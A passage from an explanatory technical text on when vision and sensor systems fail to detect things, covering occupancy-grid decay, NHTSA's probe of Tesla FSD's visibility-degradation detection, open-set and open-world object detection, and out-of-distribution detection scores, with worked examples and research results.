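Other researchers start every tracker with a little probability spread evenly over the whole area, or reduce the weight of estimates that no measurement has updated. According to Gao and colleagues, averaging suits sensors with a low detection probability, but multiplying is better at rejecting false alarms. An engineer who chose multiplication for that reason may not have considered how it affects estimates for areas the sensors did not see.

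### How long an observation lasts

Observations go out of date, even when the sensors saw the ground clearly. In the previous section's example, an empty picture cut the chance that someone was there from 30% to 4%. Suppose that in any minute there is a 3% chance that someone enters an unoccupied courtyard and a 7% chance that an occupied one empties. These rates keep 30% of courtyards occupied in the long run. If nobody looks again, the chance that someone is there rises to 15% after five minutes, 21% after ten and 29% after half an hour, which is almost what it was before the picture was taken.

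The basic occupancy grid has no such decay, because it treats the world as static. A cell that 100 beams have crossed has log-odds of about −85, so if someone parks a van there, the scanner needs more than 60 "occupied" readings to bring the cell back to a probability of 0.5. Designers therefore cap the log-odds or let them drift back towards the starting value. The right rate of drift depends on what the map is for. A wall seen yesterday is still there, but a courtyard that had no people in it may have some within minutes. The system needs to record the time of each cell's last reading and estimate how fast people move in and out.

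### When the sensor model is wrong

Everything so far relies on the sensor model, and a wrong model can mark occupied space as free. A laser beam can pass through a glass door, leading the system to mark the door's cell as free. A smooth wall at an angle can deflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, and if the model treats the missing echo as a clear path, the map will show free space where the wall is. With the numbers used above, ten scans through the same glass door would give an estimated probability of 0.02% that anything is there.

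A model can also be right about solid objects and wrong about people. For example, a beam at waist height passes over someone lying down, and the grid marks that cell as free. Sensor coverage therefore depends on the target, and a map made for avoiding walls does not show where the sensor could have detected a person.

Weather can make a coverage map wrong from one minute to the next if the map is calculated only from a camera's position and direction. When the camera faces low sun or the vehicle drives into dust, the map still shows the road ahead as covered, but a car on that road may no longer be visible in the image. A system that relies on such a map needs a way to detect when its sensors have got worse. A US investigation of Tesla concerns a component meant to do this.

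### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. In mid-2021 the company began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. At the same time it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough, and sent it to new and existing cars as an update.

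In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation after four reports of FSD crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed that phase on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, in conditions that included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One person died and one was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect ordinary conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where the system again failed to detect the impairment or gave an alert too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

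In those further crashes, the detector missed the vehicle, and the component that should have warned of poor visibility did not warn in time. A camera-only system has to assess the quality of its images from the images alone. This is often possible. Strong glare, for example, is obvious in an image, but thin dust over an empty road may look much like thin dust with a car behind it. A radar that detects a vehicle where the cameras show none would give the system an independent sign that the cameras' view is impaired.

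The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024, under NHTSA's standing order on crashes, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

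Nine crashes cannot show how often the system fails, because they come from crash reports and news stories, where a car that warned its driver in time would probably not appear. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the day it closed the first phase. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The new phase covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. In a second summary with the same title and date as the first, NHTSA extended its concern to the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and listed six more recent incidents to examine.

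NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. In item 7, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe, among other things, any conditions of reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise. For conditions that it does recognise, Tesla has to state how long the system takes to notice them, alert the driver and hand over control. In item 8, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which is in effect a sensor model for each condition.

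In item 15, NHTSA asks Tesla for counts of correct warnings, false warnings and misses for two versions of the visibility software. These counts would give the failure rate, which cannot be calculated from the crashes alone. The item also covers the number of training and test examples that showed fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. Another item concerns the "FSD Degraded" message. Tesla changed it from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, so the warning would have been less forceful even when the system correctly detected that it could not see. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to step in.

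Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD requires active driver supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which leaves the driver responsible for what the cameras miss. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a breakthrough in "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. If that is true, glare, one of the three named conditions, would no longer be a problem on cars with that capability. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the statement. The July letter also lists some of Tesla's broader public claims, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

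Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar in messages to the editor of a trade site, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes. He argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than signal, and that cars would be safer without it. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that it has existed for years. Musk could be right about driving in general and still not answer the regulator's concern, because radar that adds noise on a clear day may be the only sensor working in dust. NHTSA considers an internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us" relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras, but the paper's contents are not public.

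Much of Tesla's evidence may remain confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Answers to the July requests were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The answer to the request about conditions that the system cannot recognise was still due on 12 August. In early December 2026 the investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall and no public answer to that request.

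## Can a model recognise an object of a kind it was never taught?

Suppose the drone's camera has a clear view of the whole courtyard, where a goat is standing. The detector was trained to label ten classes, including people, dogs and horses, but not goats. It may mark the goat as a dog or not mark it at all. Open-set recognition aims to produce a box labelled "unknown" instead, which would be more useful than either result.

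Most of the theory concerns image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole picture. An ordinary classifier has no "unknown" output. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores v into probabilities:

P(class j) = exp(v_j) / [exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_N)]

Suppose the goat scores 6 for "dog", 4 for "horse" and 0 for the other eight classes. Softmax gives 87% to dog, 12% to horse and the rest to the other eight. These probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between scores. If every score were 5 points lower, "dog" would still get 87%, even though the goat would match every class less well. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) points out that softmax confidence measures which known class fits best, not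 whether any of them fits well.

The simplest remedy is to reject every image whose highest probability is low. This helps a little, but it would not reject the goat, whose highest probability is 87%. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of unknown images get low probabilities for every class.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition in 2013. They start from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. They call the region far from known examples open space. Open-space risk is the share of the "dog" region that lies in open space:

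R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier labels x "dog" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains the open space labelled "dog" and the training examples of dogs.

In two dimensions, let S be a circle of radius 10 with the boundary running through its centre, and let the training dogs fill a circle of radius 2 on one side. The "dog" half has an area of 157 and the training dogs cover 12.6 of it, so the open-space risk is 92%. Scheirer and colleagues' classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first. If the two boundaries are 4 apart, the risk falls to 84%. A closed boundary of radius 3 around the dogs would reduce it to 56%.

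A classifier could reach zero risk by answering "dog" only for exact copies of its training pictures, but it would reject every new picture of a dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_O is this risk, R_E is the error on the training data, and λ sets how much that error counts. Their definition of risk does not specify the space in which to measure distances. Pixel space is a poor choice because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel.

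### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult measure distance in the space of class scores. A picture of a hammerhead shark also scores high for other sharks and for whales, and low for baseballs, so each class has a typical pattern across all the scores. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a calculation that compares a new image with these patterns:

1. For each class, average the scores of all the training images that the network classified correctly.
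2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve gives the probability that an image at distance d is an outlier for the class, F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ set its position, width and shape.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest scores and reduce each score. The top class loses a share of 0.9 × F(d), the next 0.8 × F(d), and so on down.
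4. Add up everything removed in step 3. The total becomes the score of an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the revised scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

(The formula printed in the paper has the exponential term where F(d) belongs, which would reduce the scores of typical images most. The version above follows the paper's description.)

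Suppose the goat's F(d) is 0.6 for dogs and 0.5 for horses. The dog score loses 54% and falls from 6 to 2.76, and the horse score loses 40% and falls from 4 to 2.4. The "unknown" class receives the 4.84 points they lost. Softmax now gives 78% to "unknown" and 10% to "dog".

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 showed known classes, 15,000 showed unknown ones, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or about 4% of the test set.

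They also prove that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only as measured in the space of scores. A goat whose scores closely match the dog pattern is not in open space, so the proof does not apply to it. Bendale and Boult accept that OpenMax will probably not reject unknown classes that are close variants of known ones. It may also fail to reject small objects, which include most objects seen from 100 metres up, because their scores may be low without departing far enough from a known pattern.

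### Does a better classifier solve the problem?

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether detecting unknown classes requires special methods. Across the standard small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for separating known from unknown ones. They then trained the plain softmax baseline for longer, with more varied versions of the training images and other standard improvements. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, its AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827, above the best published figure of 0.793 for a specialised method.

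Vaze and colleagues also replaced the highest softmax probability with the highest logit, which keeps information that softmax discards. In the goat example, taking 5 points off every score leaves the top probability at 87% but lowers the top logit from 6 to 1. When they gave a leading specialised method the same improved training, it performed almost the same on average as this simple baseline. Much of the apparent progress in the field may therefore have come from better training in general.

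The correlation was weaker on ImageNet, a much larger collection, at 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Choosing unknown classes that resembled the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points out of 100, while using ten times as many unknown classes lowered it by only about 0.6.

Later work has limited the claim. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which Vaze and Han co-wrote, reports that as accuracy rises, out-of-distribution detection improves on small datasets but gets worse on large ones. Chen and colleagues examined photographs of unknown aircraft types to which a classifier gives at least 90% confidence. The system accepted 48% of these images as known types when an older network supplied the image features, and 87% when a stronger network did. However, the share of known aircraft that it both accepted and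 classified correctly rose from 10% to 50% with the stronger network.

This does not refute Vaze and colleagues, who measured AUROC, while Chen and colleagues compared the two networks at particular thresholds. But the errors that remain after thresholding are the confident ones. Chen and colleagues propose a descendant of OpenMax that accepts an image only if it lies close enough to the training examples of its predicted class. This cut the 87% to 7%, but also rejected 70% of the known aircraft. Plain softmax, with a threshold strict enough to reject as many known aircraft, still accepted 33% of the confident unknowns.

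### Why detectors lose unfamiliar objects

A detector has an output for "none of these", the background score. But annotators label only the chosen classes, and training treats every other region as background, so if unlabelled goats appear in the training photographs, the detector learns to treat goats as background. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* identifies this as one reason detectors fail to learn what objects look like in general.

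A detector may also mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) were the first to formalise open-set recognition for detectors, in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They found that detectors make this mistake, often with very high confidence, even though they are trained to reject everything outside the target classes.

In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how both errors arise by following 15,704 objects from classes that a detector had not learned. A version of the detector with outputs for only its 20 known classes placed a box on 67.3% of the objects and gave each boxed object a known label. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases.

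Adding a "not known" output to cover both background and unfamiliar objects removed almost all the wrong labels, but the detector still found only 0.52% of the unfamiliar objects. It kept just the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and patches of background outscored the unfamiliar objects. The median "not known" probability was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unfamiliar objects, probably because an unfamiliar object often resembles a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse. For 61% of the unfamiliar objects, the detector drew a well-placed box and labelled it "not known", then discarded it.

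Reversing the order, so that boxes with a lower "not known" probability came first, raised the share found to 37.6%. Zhang and colleagues raised it further, to 43.5%, by using a separate score for how tightly a box fits an object of any kind. They train this score only on boxes that overlap a labelled object enough, so it is not trained to treat unlabelled regions as empty.

### Open-world detection

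In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) set detectors a longer task, in which they must mark unfamiliar objects as unknown and then learn their classes once people have labelled them, without forgetting the earlier ones. Their detector, ORE, outperformed a baseline built on Faster R-CNN, but in the first stage it still labelled unknown objects as known ones 8,234 times. ORE also had labels for the unknown classes, which a system in use would lack. According to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), it trained on a validation set that included these labels, and without that training it mistook many known objects for unknown ones.

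Early studies mainly measured how much unknown objects disturbed the detection of known ones. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) argues that this does not measure how well a detector finds the unknown objects themselves. The usual measure is now unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the detector locates and labels "unknown".

The best detectors still miss more than half of the unknown objects in benchmark tests. On the first stage of one standard benchmark, the 2022 detector OW-DETR detected 7.5% of the unknown objects, the best 2025 method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison detected 23.6%, and NEST detected 43.5% in November 2026. Across three benchmarks and three stages, NEST detected between 29.8% and 43.5%, the highest share in the comparison every time. The comparison does not include *REAL-OW* (2026), which also reports record results on two of the benchmarks.

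Even these figures are generous, because unknown recall does not penalise false "unknown" boxes. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) warns that a detector can raise its recall just by marking more of them, and therefore allows at most 100 boxes per image. NEST works under the same limit, but 100 boxes are far more than an operator could check in every picture. Part of NEST's lead came from using more of the 100 for unknown objects, although with equal numbers of "unknown" boxes it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as its rivals.

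Penalising false boxes would require agreement on what counts as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* asks whether the tyres of a car are objects. If annotators have not labelled the tyres, a detector that marks them is penalised for finding something that is really there. The benchmarks avoid this question by hiding the labels of ordinary classes, such as buses and couches, and counting only those classes as unknown. Detectors could perform quite differently on more unusual objects.

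The label "unknown" alone also gives little to act on. NEST adds a broader category where it can, such as "animal" for a zebra. With 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, it chose the right category for about half of the unknown objects it found, or 27% of all unknown objects present. With 40 known classes and 40 unknown ones, it did so for 37% of those it found, or 17% of all unknown objects present.

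In the courtyard, open-world detection may be most useful for flagging objects of known classes that the model fails to recognise. If it labelled a person under a blanket "unknown", the operator would still have a reason to look again. The benchmarks do not measure this benefit, because all their unknown objects come from new classes.

### Searching by name

Open-vocabulary detectors, such as SAM 3, take a text prompt instead of relying on a fixed list of classes. Many of them convert the prompt and each region of the image into vectors in a shared space, then mark the regions whose vectors are close to the prompt's. An operator can type "goat" and find a goat in the image even if nobody labelled goats for that task.

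But an open-vocabulary detector finds a goat only if someone types "goat". Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that the closed list has only moved from the training data to the prompts. They ran seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 everyday photographs, and for each photograph they removed the classes it contained from the prompts. Every detection was then an error, and the detectors made between about 20 and 300 per image. Many of these had low scores, so a threshold could remove them. But at a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at best about one detection in five was correct. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found did not clearly hold either. The detector with the highest accuracy on known classes was the worst at separating correct detections from these errors.

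Prompting with every noun in the dictionary does not solve the problem. When Miller and colleagues gave open-vocabulary classifiers a longer list of prompts, the models got worse both at naming known classes and at rejecting unknown ones. Another idea is to add decoys, such as random strings of letters, and reject whatever matches a decoy best. For one classifier, 2,500 random words cut errors on unknown objects by more than half but lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%. In one detector, 100 random vectors removed every such error but left only 371 of 14,670 correct detections.

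An operator could instead type a general prompt, such as "object". *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested general prompts, among others, on street photographs with computer-generated objects in the road. The open-vocabulary detectors all did much better than Faster R-CNN, which scored under 2.5% on a scale where 100% means finding every object with no false alarms. Their broad training helps, but every model's results depended strongly on the wording, even between general prompts with similar meanings. The objects that one detector, Grounding DINO, missed were also clustered in particular parts of the image. An empty output may therefore be due to the prompt's wording or the object's position.

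Longer descriptions bring other problems. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) used prompts for specific products, whose names were often missing from the detectors' vocabulary. When the prompt described the packaging instead, the detectors often matched individual words rather than the whole description and drew false boxes. A description also narrows the search, so finding no "person in a red coat" doesn't rule out a person in a blue coat. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), a benchmark for the effects of wording, separates prompts that keep a category's meaning from those that add an attribute or a setting.

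Even with the right name, a detector has to learn when to return nothing. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) adapts SAM 3 to find damage in structures such as tunnels. When every training prompt matched something in the image, different prompts ended up marking the same region. The method therefore adds prompts for each type of damage that annotators did not mark in an image, with an empty output as the correct answer. It also adds prompts for things unrelated to the damage, but removes any that share a word with a real category. Otherwise, the prompt "water" could teach the model to return nothing for pictures of water leaking in. The method still treats unmarked damage as absent, so if an annotator overlooked a crack, the model learns to return nothing for "crack" in a picture that shows one.

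## Can a model tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Suppose snow falls overnight, and the next picture of the courtyard looks unlike anything in the detector's training data. It may contain no new kind of object, so open-set recognition has nothing to label "unknown". But the detection probability that researchers measured in summer may no longer hold, and an operator who sees no detections needs to know that. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to give this warning. A program scores each input and flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

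The formulas are simple, and most reuse numbers that an image classifier already computes. They often do well on benchmarks, but researchers disagree about whether they measure unfamiliarity at all.

### The main scores

The oldest of these scores is the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Confidence separated these photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The score can rank inputs well even when it is badly wrong as a probability. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually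 even higher on real digits.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, the raw class scores. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −log[exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_N)]

Here v_1 to v_N are the logits, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. The goat in the previous section has an energy of −6.14. Lowering every logit by 5 points would raise the energy to −1.14 without changing the confidence.

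*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 100% confident about a familiar photograph and 99% confident about a photograph of a house number, but gave them clearly different energies, −11.19 and −7.11. Replacing confidence with energy cut the average FPR@95 across six collections of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

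Other scores use the features that the network computes just before the logits. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied to neural networks:

M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

In this formula, z is the input's list of features and μ_c is the average for class c. The matrix Σ records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Dividing by Σ expresses the distance in units of normal variation. If one feature normally varies by 4 units among dogs and another by 1 unit, an image 4 units from the average scores 1 if the difference is in the first feature and 16 if it is in the second. The final score is the distance to the nearest class.

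A generative model doesn't need classes. It learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, and the program flags images with low density. This method has failed in some very strange ways, although it looks like the most direct approach.

Image-text models allow a fifth kind of score, based on the similarity between an image's vector h and a label's vector t. A method called MCM applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the known class names, and uses the highest probability as its score. NegLabel adds a long list of names for things outside the known classes:

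s(x) = Σ_known exp(h·t/τ) / [Σ_known exp(h·t/τ) + Σ_other exp(h·t/τ)]

With the usual setting of τ = 0.01, small differences in similarity can change the scores greatly. Suppose a picture of a goat has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog", 0.24 to "horse" and at most 0.15 to the other known names. Its MCM score is 73%. If the extra list contains "goat", with a similarity of 0.30, the NegLabel score is below 1% and the program flags the picture. If the list contains only poorly matching names such as "teapot", the NegLabel score is near 100%.

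### Uncertain labels and distant features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to these formulas will make a classifier trained only on known classes a reliable OOD detector. Confidence and energy reflect how firmly the classifier can assign one of its known labels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and neither always tracks it.

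A classifier can fail to recognise that an input is unlike its training data because it needs to learn only the features that separate its training classes. If it is trained to separate cars from trucks, it may never learn the features that show a dog is neither. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence that it had for real trucks.

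These are toy classifiers, and a network that has to separate a thousand classes must learn far more features, so results from larger classifiers are more telling. Li and colleagues tested 14 models for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, on three sets of unfamiliar images: close-up textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and photographs of other classes from a set introduced in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). FPR@95 averaged more than 60% for each of four scores based on logits, and 66.5% for plain confidence. The largest model did better than that average, accepting 45% of the ImageNet-OOD images when its highest logit was the score.

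Some of these errors came from unfamiliar images that the models labelled with confidence. For example, the scores could hardly separate pictures of striped textures from familiar photographs. Other errors came from familiar images that were hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a computer and a mug on it, so more than one label is right. The models were rightly much less certain about these. But when Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with the ImageNet-OOD images, AUROC was only about 0.6. Low confidence could just as easily mean that an image shows several things to label as that it is unfamiliar.

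To find out how many of the errors came from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real system could use it, because it needs training examples of the kind of unfamiliar image that it must recognise. It still made errors on the harder sets, which Li and colleagues call irreducible errors. That word is a little strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary through the last layer's features, and a curved boundary or an earlier layer might do better. The images themselves contain more information, since people can tell dogs from cats.

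The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, mainly because it includes every feature. Suppose a network has 768 independent features and an unfamiliar object differs from the training data in only one, by five standard deviations. That feature alone would separate the object from familiar images almost perfectly. But the squared distance adds up the squared deviations of all 768 features. For familiar images, this sum averages about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The unusual feature adds only about 25, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

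Li and colleagues raised AUROC by more than 10 points out of 100 on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images. But they needed those images to choose the directions. For one model, the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist pictures.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, also found that detectors trained on unfamiliar images had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. They trained a linear detector on several sets of unfamiliar images, then tested it both on new images from a set it had seen, which is the usual test, and on a set it had never seen. For ImageNet models, AUROC fell from 0.989 on the usual test to 0.917 on the unseen set. For classifiers of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747,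 and a score that used no unfamiliar images did better, at 0.808. Tuning a single number on one set of unfamiliar images, as many papers do, was harmless.

The oracle's lead over ordinary scores comes partly from knowing which dataset it will face, so much of that lead is unavailable to any detector that must handle unexpected inputs. The oracle supports the claim that something is wrong, but it doesn't show how well a better method could perform.

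### Attempted repairs

An obvious remedy is to show the classifier some unfamiliar images during training. This is called outlier exposure. The classifier learns to label known images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the outliers:

loss = (error on known images) + α × (distance from an even spread on outliers)

Liu and colleagues used a variant that gives outliers a high energy, with a huge set of small web images as the outliers, and cut average FPR@95 on their six test sets to 3.3%. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar training images from the chosen outliers. Its performance on other inputs depends on how much they resemble those outliers, and there is no general theoretical guarantee that it will carry over. *AOE* (2026) reports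 that, for CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.999 on one set of unfamiliar images and between 0.77 and 0.84 on the other five.

Outlier exposure can also damage the classifier. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy on known classes fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, when the photographs came from other collections or had blur, snow or noise added. Training had lowered the network's confidence on all unusual inputs, including unusual pictures of known classes. The drone's detector could therefore get slightly better at recognising unfamiliar animals but become less accurate on people in snow.

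Adding an extra class for "anything else" fails in a similar way. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another approach looks at whether several models agree. An ensemble is a set of networks that researchers train separately on the same data. The total uncertainty of its averaged answer has two parts:

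H(average answer) = average of H(each answer) + disagreement

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If two networks both give 50% to dog and 50% to horse, the image is ambiguous but the networks do not disagree. If one gives 100% to dog and the other gives 100% to horse, all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Statisticians call uncertainty from disagreement epistemic, meaning that there is too little data to settle which model is right. It seems the right thing to measure for a goat, since nothing in the training data determined how to label one.

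Li and colleagues object that disagreement between models disappears for the wrong reason. With enough familiar data, every plausible model gives the same answers, even if the training data still include no goats. In their experiment, a model trained on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at using its uncertainty to detect other things as they gave it more examples of those three classes. The experiment is weaker than the argument because it varied only the network's last layer. Whole networks with different starting points could keep disagreeing for longer, but they too may all classify a goat as a dog.

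Combining scores hasn't solved the problem either. Adding confidence to the Mahalanobis distance helped some models detect texture images, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Larger models and more training data have not eliminated detection errors. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers generally had a higher AUROC for new classes. But in a separate comparison of twelve models, the largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, learned its features from internet-scale data, and the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. The best real score performed worse than the oracle. Some large models improved abruptly because their developers had first trained them on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, so the "unfamiliar" classes were probably not new to them.

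### Why a better density model can detect worse

Generative models can fail badly at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, even though they learn what familiar images look like instead of which label to give them. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.091, where guessing would score 0.5. In about 91% of pairs containing one image of each kind, the model gave the house number the higher likelihood.

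By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A density model supplies only the bottom half of the ratio. Li and colleagues show the effect with a one-dimensional example. Familiar data follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible density model matches the familiar curve exactly, so it scores a value as more unusual the further it lies from 0 in either direction. Its AUROC is about 0.86.

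A bell curve centered on −3 is a terrible density model here, because it assigns low probability to nearly all of the familiar data. But it ranks almost every value by how far to the right it lies, which is the correct ranking because unfamiliar values lie to the right. Its AUROC is 0.92. The true model has a lower AUROC because it flags −2 as readily as 2, even though a value of −2 almost certainly comes from the familiar data.

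The bad model detects unfamiliar data better only because its error happens to be in the direction away from that data. If the unfamiliar values lay around −2, its AUROC would drop to 0.08, while the true model's would stay at 0.86. The true model is therefore the safer choice when we don't know where unfamiliar data will lie, but a better fit to familiar data doesn't necessarily improve detection.

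The same thing happens with real images. Li and colleagues modelled the features of ImageNet photographs with a set of bell curves, one for each class, then made the curves fit worse in steps. Detection of ImageNet-OOD pictures improved at every step. A large image generator trained on ImageNet did very poorly at detecting close-up textures as unfamiliar, because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them.

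One proposed fix is to test whether an input is typical of the training data, rather than whether it has high density. The numbers in a small colour image form a point in 3,072 dimensions. If each number varied independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, almost every image would lie about 55 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but almost no images would lie near it, so a test of typical distance would flag a point there. According to Barkley and colleagues, one typicality test raised the AUROC for house numbers to 0.87, but reached only 0.55 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10.

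Li and colleagues reply that the result depends on which property is used to judge whether an input is typical. A test based on the average of the 3,072 numbers would classify the centre point as typical, since almost every image has an average near 0. In a related example, they describe a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If it has as many pictures of cats as of dogs, any one dog breed is 100 times rarer than any one cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies rates dogs as much more unusual than cats, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the picture shows some other animal. A person has to choose which differences count, because the training data don't determine that choice.

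### How strong is the other side?

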